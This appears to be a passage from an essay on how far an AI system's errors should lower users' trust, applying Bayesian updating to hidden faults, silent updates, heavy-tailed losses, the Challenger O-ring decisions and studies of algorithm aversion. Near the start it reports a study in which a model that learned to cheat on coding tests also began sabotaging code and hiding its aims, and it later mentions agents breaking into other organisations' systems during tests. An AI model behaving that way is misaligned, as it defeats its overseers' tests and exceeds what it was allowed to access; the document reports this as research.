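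Both studies trained models on deliberately bad examples. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) used a setup closer to ordinary training. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in real coding environments where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to sabotage code and hide its aims. Standard safety training with chat-style requests made it behave well in chats, but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

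These results support the idea that one strange error can be a sign of a much wider fault, and that good behaviour in one setting may not rule out the fault in another. They do not show how common such faults are in released models, because the researchers produced them deliberately. The results also concern hostile or deceptive behaviour. Every sound model sometimes gets a date wrong or makes a mistake in arithmetic, so an error of that kind is very weak evidence of such a fault.

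### Deployed systems do change

Companies often change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and trials with users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

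A system can also change when the model doesn't. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three overlapping bugs that had made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was in the software that used the model's calculations to choose words.

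The first bug made errors cluster by user, which made a single error informative. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later requests were likely to go there too, so some users had one bad answer after another while most noticed nothing. A user's recent experience could therefore be a better guide than the system's average performance. Anthropic's regular tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered well from isolated mistakes.

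These cases show that regime shifts happen in widely used AI systems, but not that they happen often enough to explain most errors. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it withdrew one update soon after release. For someone who asks ten questions a day, one bad change a year is roughly one per 3,650 uses. If a system normally makes an error once in a thousand uses, and a bad change would make that error common, then under the regime-shift filter seeing the error implies about a 21% chance that the system has changed. If the system normally makes the error in 5% of uses, the chance is below 1%. These estimates rest on a single event, so they could easily be several times too high or too low.

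Businesses can often keep a fixed version of a model, which protects them from updates like OpenAI's. A fixed version would not necessarily have protected them from Anthropic's bugs, which affected the infrastructure around the model.

### Incident records say little about the worst losses

The evidence is weakest for heavy tails. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports. They can show that a kind of harm is possible, but they usually do not record how many times people used the system without harm, so they cannot give the probability of harm per use. They rarely measure losses in the same units, and they mix errors by AI systems with deliberate misuse by people, such as fraud with faked voices.

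News coverage also makes the tail look heavier than it is, because large losses are more likely to be reported. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2, and the chance that a loss is reported rises with the square root of its size. The reported losses will then have a tail index of only 1.5 over the range where that relationship holds. Some companies may keep their largest losses secret, which would make the tail look lighter.

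Even perfect records would have to include many events to show how heavy the tail is. With 25 recorded losses and an estimated tail index of 1.5, the true index could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.1. The expected loss is finite only if the index is above 1, so 25 losses would be too few to settle whether it is finite.

The evidence is better on why some errors are hard to undo. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. They also point out that restoring an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done elsewhere, and that a restored agent may repeat a payment. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Such cases make very large losses more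 plausible, but they don't provide an estimate of the tail index.

A user can often learn more about the worst case from what the system is able to do. A chatbot that only suggests recipes and an agent that can transfer a company's money may run on the same model and make errors equally often, but the agent can cause much larger losses. If the agent can spend at most $100 without approval, that limit caps the direct financial loss from an unapproved payment, as in the Pareto update with a maximum loss. The limit doesn't cap the harm from a leaked password or a deleted database.

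## Which errors should shake trust, and how far should the distrust spread?

AI systems often make ordinary mistakes, and most are poor evidence of a hidden fault or a recent change. People remember errors that are strange, funny or frightening, but these are not always the ones that should worry a user. An error's value as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely a faulty system is to make that error than a sound one.

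### A memorable error and a dull one

Suppose a small business uses an AI assistant to read receipts and add up expenses. The supplier says the assistant passes every sum to a calculator program. The owner thinks there is a 2% chance that this link is broken and the language model is guessing the totals.

The assistant misses a smudged decimal point and records a $42.00 lunch as $4,200. Everyone in the office hears about the error, but it is weak evidence of a broken calculator link, because reading smudged receipts has little to do with adding. If an assistant with a working link misreads 2% of smudged receipts and one with a broken link misreads 3%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the chance that the link is broken rises from 2% to 3%.

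Now suppose the first error is instead a monthly total that is one cent too low. With a working calculator, a wrong total might appear once in 10,000 sums. A language model that guesses might get one total in 20 wrong. The likelihood ratio is 500, so the error raises the chance that the link is broken from 2% to 91%, and the predicted chance that the next total is wrong from 0.1% to 4.6%.

The misread receipt could still cost the business far more than the missing cent. That is a good reason to check receipts, but not to doubt the sums.

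A bizarre error isn't necessarily evidence of a fault either. If a sound system and a faulty one are equally unlikely to produce it, the odds that the system is faulty stay the same, unless the error suggests a cause the user had not considered.

### Accidents as signals

Risk researchers used a similar idea to explain why public reactions to accidents often don't match the death toll. Some analysts had proposed formulas that calculated an accident's impact on society from the number of people it killed. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued against all such formulas, partly because accidents signal future trouble. An accident that does little direct harm can have enormous consequences if it leads people to expect more accidents, or worse ones.

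Slovic returned to the idea in *Perception of risk* (1987), an article on how people judge hazardous activities and technologies. He wrote that people understand how trains crash, so even a crash that kills many passengers may cause little wider alarm. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor may alarm a whole country, because people see it as a warning of something worse.

Bayes' rule can justify this difference. People already knew that trains occasionally crash, so one more crash is weak evidence that something is wrong with railways in general. A reactor accident may be far more probable if the experts have misjudged the reactor than if they understand it, so one accident can be strong evidence that they have misjudged it.

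A critic could object that this research describes how people interpret accidents, and that people may be wrong. Frightening technology and heavy news coverage can make an ordinary accident look like a warning, in which case its "signal value" would only reflect the same overreaction.

The objection is right that perceived and actual signal value can differ, but investigators can often check the actual value, for example by looking for the same defect at other plants. Counting only the damage is also dangerous, because an accident that nearly killed someone would then count for nothing. NASA officials made this kind of mistake before the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger.

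### Eroded seals on the Space Shuttle

Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its solid-fuel rocket boosters. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman examined how officials had interpreted earlier signs of trouble.

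On several previous flights, gas had eroded the O-rings or leaked past them, and the shuttle had landed safely each time. Officials took these landings as evidence that it was safe to fly again with the same problem. Feynman compared this reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. He argued that the design did not allow for any erosion, so any erosion meant the joints were not working as the engineers expected. Nobody understood why, so the next erosion might be much deeper.

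On one space shuttle flight, an O-ring had eroded a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. Officials described this as a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge built to carry more than its expected load. He argued that if the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and there was no safety factor.

A simple calculation, not Feynman's, shows how much engineers could learn from a harmless flight with an eroded seal. Suppose the engineers are 99% sure they understand the joints. If they are right, seals erode on one flight in 1,000 and the chance of losing a shuttle is one in 100,000, the figure NASA's managers gave. If they are wrong, seals erode on half of all flights and the chance of loss is one in 50.

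The erosion makes the odds that the engineers are wrong 500 times higher. The safe landing lowers those odds by only 2%, because even a shuttle with badly understood joints would usually land safely. Together, the two observations raise the chance that the engineers are wrong from 1% to 83%, and the predicted chance of losing the next shuttle from about one in 5,000 to about one in 60.

The shuttle's good record offered little reassurance. Even if each flight had carried a one in 50 chance of loss, there would have been a 62% chance of no disaster in the 24 flights before Challenger's last. Feynman reports that working engineers put the risk at roughly one in 100, a thousand times the managers' figure.

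Near misses by AI systems deserve the same attention. If an agent tries to delete the wrong folder and fails only because it lacks permission, the user loses nothing, but the attempt is as good evidence of a fault as a successful deletion would have been.

### Obvious errors

If people judge errors by their diagnostic value, they should react more strongly to some errors than to others of the same size. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, presented in 2026) tested this in four experiments. It defines a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise.

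In the first experiment, participants avoided an algorithm that made blatant mistakes, but less so when the researchers had increased the participants' expertise. The second and fourth experiments compared blatant mistakes with equally wrong but less obvious ones. Blatant mistakes made people more likely to avoid both a predictive model in an estimation task and a large language model in a reasoning task. People also avoided a human adviser after a blatant mistake, much as they avoided an algorithm. The third experiment repeated an influential earlier study of algorithm aversion, and its results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion there too.

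These results fit the diagnostic reading, because a competent adviser should rarely make a mistake that a beginner can see. They also fit a simpler explanation, that people can react only to errors they notice and should react less when they are unsure that an answer was wrong. To separate the two, researchers would need to know whether advisers who make blatant mistakes go on to do worse than those whose mistakes are harder to see. If both groups do equally well afterwards, people who avoid only the advisers who made blatant mistakes are putting too much weight on how obvious a mistake is.

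Distrust also depends on what people compare the AI with. In two experiments where people chose between an AI and a human forecaster, *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) found that aversion to the AI disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. People turned against the AI when its error was larger than they would have expected from a human, not merely when it did worse than they had expected of an AI.

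This counts against the diagnostic reading. An error is evidence of a fault if a sound AI would be unlikely to make it, whether or not a human would have made it too. Comparing the AI with a human can still be a sensible way to choose between two forecasters.

### Errors on easy tasks

An error on an easy task also seems revealing, since a tool that fails at simple things may be unreliable at everything. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) examined how 577 American adults reacted to such errors. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

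Participants first watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The diagrams had between three and seven boxes, some in a simple chain and others with an extra feature such as a fork. The researchers made the tool fail one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 each time it succeeded. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. The best strategy under this rule is to bid exactly what using the tool is worth. Someone who cares only about average earnings and expects the tool to succeed half the time should bid $0.25.

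The last column of the table shows what such a person would bid if they started with a uniform prior and learned only from the ten demonstrations.

| Errors in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Bid under the Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.42 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.33 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors led to lower bids, as Anthis and colleagues expected. Low bids don't prove that participants underrated the tool, because they also had to write their own instructions for it, and some may have disliked the risk of losing money. But their bids fell less from one error to five than the Beta model's did, so they showed no sign of overreacting.

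The kind of error made little difference to how much people bid. Those who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, compared with $0.25 for those who had seen failures on hard ones, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.161). Easy errors had a larger effect on how useful participants expected AI to be, which the researchers measured with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

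Anthis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people thought a system was less accurate if it had failed on easy tasks. Those studies measured beliefs rather than bids, so easy errors may change what people believe about a tool without much effect on what they will pay for it.

The bids therefore neither support nor refute the diagnostic reading. The new diagrams ranged from easy to hard. Participants who concluded that the tool was bad at simple diagrams and good at complex ones should have bid less for the simple ones and more for the complex ones, so their average bid might not have changed.

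It is also unclear whether they should have treated errors on easy tasks as stronger evidence of a fault. Even sound AI tools often fail at things that people find easy and succeed at things they find hard, a pattern known as the "jagged frontier". If a sound tool fails on 10% of easy tasks, the same failure only doubles the odds that the tool is faulty. The strength of the evidence depends on how easy the task is for a sound tool of that type. Anthis and colleagues give the example of calculators, which people trust because they know what calculators can do, even though those abilities are nothing like a person's.

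### What an explanation can rule out

An error often has several possible causes, some much more worrying than others. A credible explanation can restore a user's trust by ruling out the more worrying ones.

In the earlier hidden-fault example, an error after ten successes raised the predicted chance of failure from 0.2% to 10.7%. If the supplier then proves that a power cut caused the error and would have affected a sound system just as badly, the error is no longer evidence of a fault, and the prediction returns to 0.2%. If the user is only 80% sure of the explanation, and would stay at 10.7% if it were false, the prediction falls to about 2.3%.

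A supplier's explanation for an error gives the user a reason to change their mind only if the supplier would be unlikely to offer it when it is false. A supplier that blames a power cut after every error gives no such reason. An honest explanation can also lower trust, for example by revealing that the same bug affects every answer.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) provides early evidence that explanations affect trust. In three studies, students judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

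This fits the idea that people lose trust partly because they don't know what an error means. But the explanation made students trust and rely on the aid more even when that was unwarranted. Once they knew why the aid made errors, they may have expected fewer of them. Knowing why an aid makes mistakes helps only if the user can avoid the situations that cause them, or if the known cause is less serious than the other possible causes.

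NASA had a misleading explanation of this kind for its O-rings, a mathematical model that estimated how much rubber the hot gas would remove. Feynman points out that its central formula came from fitting a curve to data on a similar material rather than from understanding the process. Some data points were twice the curve's value and others were half, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising. Although the model made the erosion look understood, it gave no good grounds for ruling out a disaster.

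### From one kind of task to another

A user who decides that an error is serious still has to decide which of the system's other abilities to doubt. Suppose an assistant has summarised 999 emails without an error but has translated only two contracts, both correctly.

For each kind of task, the user starts with a Beta prior with a = b = 0.5, which is highest near 0 and 1 and so suits someone who expects the assistant to be either very good or very bad at that task. After two correct translations, the predicted chance of an error in the next one is 0.5/3, or 16.7%. If the third translation is wrong, the predicted chance rises to 1.5/4, or 37.5%.

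The predicted chance of an error in the next email summary is 0.5/1,000, or 0.05%. If the assistant's translation and summarizing abilities are unrelated, the bad translation doesn't change that estimate. Even if the user counted the bad translation as a bad summary, the chance would rise only to 0.15%. So one error can justify a large loss of trust in the assistant's translations and almost none in its summaries.

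An error should reduce trust more in tasks that the user has never tried. Suppose the user is considering asking the assistant to check a tax return. With no evidence, the prior gives a 50% chance of an error. If there is a 20% chance that the assistant's error rate is the same for tax returns as for contracts, and otherwise the two are unrelated, the bad translation raises the predicted chance of an error from 43.3% to 47.5%. If there is a 90% chance that the rates are the same, it rises from 20.0% to 38.8%. The more likely the user thinks it is that tasks share an error rate, the further distrust should spread to untested ones.

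### Do people expect too much similarity?

People seem to expect an AI's abilities in different areas to be more closely correlated than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave each of 203 online workers 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Two thirds of the participants then saw the true scores. The researchers had chosen AI systems and people with similar accuracy on each topic.

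Participants who saw the true scores still expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they did for a person, although the actual correlations between topics were similar for the AI systems and the people. After the first round, those who judged one of the less accurate AI systems lowered their estimates by similar amounts on all four topics, even maths and video games, where their first estimates had been too low on average.

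For those two topics, distrust spread in the wrong direction. Kelly and colleagues also found that participants learned, to some extent, to distinguish the AI's strengths from its weaknesses. The study used trivia questions and language models that are now several years old, so it doesn't measure how closely the abilities of current systems are correlated. Anthis and colleagues cite later work by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) as evidence that people who have seen an AI do one task often struggle to predict how well it will do another.

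Even a strong belief that abilities are linked doesn't justify distrusting a well-tested ability. Suppose the user in the earlier example began 90% sure that the assistant's error rates for summaries and translations were the same, and gave the other 10% to the rates being unrelated. After 999 good summaries and two good translations, the user would be 96% sure the rates were the same and would put the chance of a bad translation at only 0.7%.

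A bad translation then raises the chance of another to 35%, but raises the chance of a bad summary only from 0.050% to 0.057%. The user's belief that the two error rates are the same falls from 96% to about 7%, because a system that summarises so reliably would hardly ever produce a bad translation if it translated equally well. The user should conclude that the assistant is worse at translating than they thought, and that its success with emails was a poor guide to its other abilities.

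This calculation assumes that the assistant hasn't changed. If the bad translation came just after an update, the user should check a few summaries too. The error itself may also point to a cause that affects other tasks. A mistranslated legal term is mainly a reason to doubt other legal translations, but a false claim to have checked the work is a reason to doubt such claims about any task.

Feynman looked for a shared cause in this way. Challenger's main engines had worked perfectly on its last flight, but he investigated them too, because the accident might have revealed a weakness in how NASA judged safety. He found that officials had relaxed their standards for cracked turbine blades much as they had for eroded seals. At first, they certified engines for at most half as long as the engines had run without failure. They later allowed blades to run for as long as it had taken a crack to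 appear, and then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure.

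## What stops the argument from excusing any loss of trust?

Any user who has overreacted to an error can claim afterwards to have suspected a fault, and a suitable prior will make the reaction consistent with Bayes' rule, however extreme it was. In the regime-shift example, a sound system errs once in a thousand uses and a faulty one on 30% of uses. A user whose predicted chance of failure jumps to 2% after an error can claim to have believed that the system becomes faulty about once in 14,000 uses. To justify a jump to 10%, the claimed rate would be once in 2,000 uses, and for 25%, once in 200. To justify a prediction above 30%, the user would have to claim to have suspected a fault that causes errors more often.

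The same freedom can justify not reacting at all. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that people can rationally keep a belief despite contrary evidence by putting some of the blame on auxiliary hypotheses, the extra assumptions that connect the belief to what they observe. A loyal user could blame every error on a badly worded request. If the argument justifies both this and a collapse of trust, it gives no guidance on how to react.

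### Explanations that cannot fail

Psychologists have had this dispute about Bayesian explanations in general. *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) argues that researchers can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the utility function until almost any behaviour looks optimal.

One example is an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. A Bayesian model explained it by assuming that people expect things to move slowly and rely on that expectation when they can't see well. Other researchers then found that fast objects can seem to move faster at low contrast. Two defenders of the model replied that it could fit these results too, if its prior probability rose at high speeds.

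Football goalkeepers, for example, save more penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they usually jump early. One analysis explained jumping early as rational by assuming that goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal if they stood still. If they had waited instead, the same approach could have explained that as rational too, by assuming a different utility function.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that the objection confuses a framework with the models built within it. No experiment can directly refute the Bayesian framework, any more than one could refute the germ theory of disease. A framework survives if it keeps producing models that make successful new predictions. A particular model can fail, and the assumptions of a Bayesian model are at least explicit. They add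 that most such models are attempts to explain behaviour, not claims that people are optimal.

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, answer that a good fit is still weak evidence for any particular prior, because a different prior might fit just as well. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* raises the related problem that researchers choose which tasks and models to report. Someone defending users' distrust could likewise choose a different model for each person, explaining one reaction by a hidden fault, another by a regime shift and a third by a heavy tail.

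Both sides agree that a claim of optimal behaviour needs strong constraints on the model's assumptions. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of everyday predictions, such as how long a man of a given age will live, in which the researchers took the priors from real statistics. Calling a loss of trust reasonable is also a claim of optimal behaviour, so the prior behind it must come from somewhere other than the loss of trust itself.

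### How common are the faults?

In the regime-shift example, the user put the chance that the system had already become faulty at 1% before the error. The error raised the predicted chance of failure to 22.6%. If the user had started at 0.01%, the same error would have raised it only to about 1%. The error is 300 times as probable from a faulty system as from a working one in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to the prior.

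Bowers and Davis illustrate this sensitivity with a test that detects 99.5% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After a positive result, a patient whose prior risk was 0.5% has a 33% chance of having cancer, while a patient whose prior risk was one in three has a 98% chance. Bowers and Davis cite a study in which 95 of 100 doctors gave an answer close to the test's detection rate, as if prior risk made no difference.

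The suspicion of a fault is also a base rate, so a user can neglect it. Suppose a user believes there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the system has become faulty, but gives this belief too little weight, raising the prior odds to the power of one half. This turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into odds of about 1 to 100. After the error, this user reaches the same 22.6% as someone who had a well-founded suspicion of 1%. Only their beliefs before the error show that one of them made a mistake.

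This is a form of base-rate neglect in which the user remembers the system's own record but gives too little weight to how rarely systems of this kind develop such faults.

Evidence can show whether a suspicion of 1% is plausible. A company that runs many similar systems could thoroughly inspect 300 that seem to be working well. If 1% of such systems were secretly faulty, it would have only about a 5% chance of finding no faulty ones. The history of changes can also provide an estimate. With the other rates in the example unchanged, the earlier figure of one bad ChatGPT update per 3,650 uses implies a suspicion of about 0.1% before the error and a predicted chance of failure of about 6.5% after it. Even a rough estimate is better than a number chosen to justify the loss of trust.

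### Small gains have to balance a rare large drop

A prior also commits the user to particular reactions to good news. Before any use, a Bayesian's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Otherwise they would already know which way the evidence was likely to move them, and should have moved already. For the suspicion that the system is faulty, this means

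chance of an error × rise after an error = chance of a success × fall after a success

In the example, suspicion is 1.0% before a use, and the chance of an error is 0.4%. An error raises suspicion by about 74 percentage points, to 75%, and a success lowers it by 0.3 points, to 0.7%. Both sides of the equation come to about 0.3 points. (The possibility of a change before the next use cancels out this fall, so the user's trust can look constant through a long clean run even though each success counts in the system's favour.)

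The 74-point rise in suspicion is possible only because the user expects an error about once in 250 uses. If the user expected one in 20 uses, and each success still lowered suspicion by 0.3 points, an error could raise it by only about 6 points. A person's beliefs are therefore inconsistent if they say occasional mistakes are normal, take little comfort from each success and then lose all trust at the first mistake.

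The rule also limits how likely users can think they are to become suspicious over a longer period. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that a system has had a fault from the start, and expects the first error, whenever it comes, to make them 75% sure of it. A sound system has a 63% chance of making at least one ordinary error in its next 1,000 uses. The user's belief in the fault after those uses would then average at least 47%, which is inconsistent with a belief of 1% today. To be consistent, the user must think there is at most a 1 in 75 chance of ever becoming 75% sure of this fault.

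A late error is therefore much weaker evidence of a frequent hidden fault than an early one. This limit doesn't apply in the same way to a regime shift, because the system may really change. If the chance of a change after each use is 0.3%, the chance of at least one change over 1,000 uses is 95%, so the user should expect to become suspicious at some point and will usually be right.

### Deep distrust should not last

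The predicted chance of failure cannot exceed the faulty system's error rate. Very deep distrust is therefore justified only if the user suspects a fault that causes very frequent errors, and a few successes are strong evidence against such a fault. The table varies how often a faulty system errs, while keeping the sound system's error rate at 0.1% and the chance of a change at 0.3%.

| Faulty system's error rate | Predicted failure before the error | Just after the error | After 10 further successes | After 50 further successes |
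|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4% | 68% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 22.6% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 1.4% |

The worst fault justifies the greatest alarm, but two successes are enough to lower the predicted chance of failure from 68% to 3%. The mildest fault can justify slight concern for much longer.

A more general limit applies whatever kind of fault the user suspects. If the user still gives the system a one in four chance of being sound after the error, they must give it nearly the same chance of succeeding on all of the next five uses. The probability of five successes in a row is the product of the user's predictions for each of them. Five predictions of 75% multiply to only 24%, slightly less than the probability that the system is sound and succeeds all five times. So trust cannot stay at 75% through five successful uses, and someone who keeps it there for months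 of good performance needs another justification.

Several reasons can justify continued caution after a run of successes. If an error could ruin the user, a 2.8% predicted chance of failure may still be too high to rely on the system. That is a reason to keep avoiding the system, but not to keep a low estimate of its performance. The successes may also have come on other tasks, and fifty good email summaries are little evidence of whether an assistant can now translate contracts.

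Finally, the user may not see any further successes. Someone who abandons the system at 22.6% never gets the ten good results that would bring the figure down, and if the system could have changed again in the meantime, their suspicion should rise. Their distrust can be both lasting and consistent with Bayes' rule. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) describes a similar problem that can arise when a person, such as a doctor, oversees a machine that makes repeated recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy. Because the stakes are high, the doctor concentrates on the best decision for the current patient, not on finding out how good the machine is. If the doctor follows a recommendation to perform a biopsy, the result shows whether the recommendation was right, but a doctor who overrules the recommendation and sends the patient home may never find out.

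Under some conditions the doctor can never learn whether the machine is better. *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, an article from the researchers' own business school, ESMT Berlin, points out that a person who regularly overrules an algorithm may therefore not be averse to algorithms.

This excuses the doctor's belief more than it excuses the lack of information. A user can often get that information without much risk where an inexpensive trial is possible. After the error in the main example, the system has about a 26% chance of completing ten harmless test tasks without a mistake. If it does, the predicted chance of failure falls to 2.8%. Checking every answer also lets a user keep learning about the system, which closing the account would prevent.

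### Testing beliefs without knowing the prior

A researcher usually can't see what a user believed about faults before the error. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) use the balance of expected beliefs to test people's reactions without knowing their prior beliefs. They compare how much a person's stated probability moves with how much more certain the person becomes.

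Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is the probability multiplied by one minus itself, so it is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a Bayesian with a correct prior, average movement must equal the average reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

Their simplest example uses two fair coins, tossed in turn. The probability of two heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0%, a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 50%, and the second coin then takes it to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 25% × 75%.

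In the regime-shift example, one error raises suspicion from 1% to 75%, a movement (squared change) of 0.55, while a success barely changes it. Errors occur in one use in 250, so the average movement is about 0.002 per use, the same as the average reduction in uncertainty. A sharp drop in trust therefore passes the test if it is as rare as the user's beliefs imply.

The test is especially sensitive to base-rate neglect. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, people who neglected base rates, by raising their prior odds to the power of 0.85 after each of 20 signals, showed 66% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. People who instead exaggerated each signal, by raising its likelihood ratio to the power of 1.15, showed only 16% more. Among more than 3,000 real forecasters of political events around the world, the excess was about 20%.

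To apply the test to trust in AI, researchers would have to ask users repeatedly how likely one fixed yes-or-no statement is to be true, such as "last week's update introduced a fault". Asking for the chance that the next answer is wrong would not work directly, because each question would concern a different event. A trust rating from 1 to 5 would not work either, because nothing fixes how much a one-point drop means. Reports that give only an expected value have the same weakness when nobody knows how extreme the possible outcomes are. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, in that case, even wild swings could be normal for a Bayesian.

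Researchers would also have to include users who never saw an error. The many small gains in trust after successes offset the large drops after errors, and an experiment that shows everyone a failure leaves those gains out. For the usual statistical test, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 across the whole data set. With the rates in the main example, that would take five or six large drops and about 1,400 observed uses. If trust fell by only a few percentage points after each error, it would take thousands of errors.

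A wrong prior can make a Bayesian fail the test, though not always by causing too much movement. Suppose a group of users all begin with a 1% suspicion that their system is faulty, when only one system in 10,000 is, and all update correctly after one use. Nearly all of them would see a success and become a little more confident, and far fewer would see an error than the 1% prior implies. Their average movement would be only about a fifth of their average reduction in uncertainty, so the test would detect a problem in the form of too little movement.

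Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. These mistakes could cancel out, making the average reaction look rational.

### A fault the user had ruled out

All of these limits assume that the user gave the fault some probability in advance. If the user is instead certain that the system is sound and that a sound system errs once in a thousand uses, Bayes' rule keeps the predicted chance of failure at 0.1% even after ten errors in a row, though most people would eventually question those assumptions.

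Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes a learner who may switch priors after sufficiently improbable news. The learner has a working prior and a "prior over priors", which gives a probability to each of several possible priors. If the news was less probable under the working prior than some threshold, the learner uses it to update the prior over priors, then adopts whichever prior is now most probable. Otherwise, the learner keeps the working prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.

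Suppose the threshold is 0.5%. Under the learner's working prior, the system is certainly sound and has a 0.1% chance of error, while under an alternative prior it is certainly faulty and has a 30% chance. The prior over priors gives the working prior 99% and the alternative 1%. When an error occurs, its probability under the working prior is below the threshold, so the learner reconsiders. The alternative now has a probability of 75%, and the learner adopts it completely, which raises the predicted chance of failure from 0.1% to 30%.

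A Bayesian with the same 1% suspicion would have averaged the two possibilities and predicted a 22.6% chance of failure. The difference can be much larger near the point where the learner switches. If the alternative starts with slightly less than a 0.33% chance, the learner keeps the old prior and predicted failure stays at 0.1%, but if it starts with slightly more, predicted failure jumps to 30%. A Bayesian would predict about 15% in both cases. Ortoleva intended the model partly to capture people's tendency to overreact to news they had thought improbable, so a sharp loss of trust can fit the model and still be unreasonable.

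How long the new distrust lasts depends on how the learner tests the new prior. Each success has a 70% probability under that prior, so no single success would fall below the threshold for reconsidering it. Fifteen successes in a row have a probability of about 0.47%, so a learner who tested the whole run would reconsider the prior at that point.

The usual objection to such a switch is that it makes the learner inconsistent over time, which a trader who knows the learner's rule can exploit. Before the next use, the learner is willing to sell the trader a ticket for 10 cents, which it considers a fair price. The ticket pays $100 if an error on that use is followed by a second error, and the 10 cents is refunded if the first error doesn't happen. If the first error does happen, the learner values the ticket at $30 and buys it back at that price, losing $29.90. The trader can also sell the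 learner insurance that pays $29.90 after a first error, for 3 cents, which the learner again considers fair. The learner then loses 3 cents whether or not the first error happens.

The loss is small because the learner rarely changes priors. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, proves a general version of this result. A person who follows Bayes' rule except when, on rare occasions, they replace a model that has failed a test is vulnerable only to small guaranteed losses of this kind. They can also abandon a model that no amount of evidence could otherwise have changed. That benefit seems to justify the losses for a user who had never imagined the fault, but it is a poor excuse for one who had thought about it and judged it very unlikely.

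Someone who thinks of a new possibility still has to decide how probable it is. One proposed rule, "reverse Bayesianism", is to keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. In an experiment by Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann, people did not systematically depart from this rule when the new situation retained parts of the old one, but the results differed when a regime change was possible. The rule also does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

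For a newly imagined fault, the user can ask how likely it would have seemed if someone had mentioned it before the error. If the answer is one in 10,000, the error raises suspicion to 3% and the predicted chance of failure to about 1%. A user who lets the error set the prior counts the error twice. For example, starting from 3% and applying the same error again would raise suspicion to 90% and the predicted chance of failure to 27%.

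## Do people's losses of trust follow the pattern the argument predicts?

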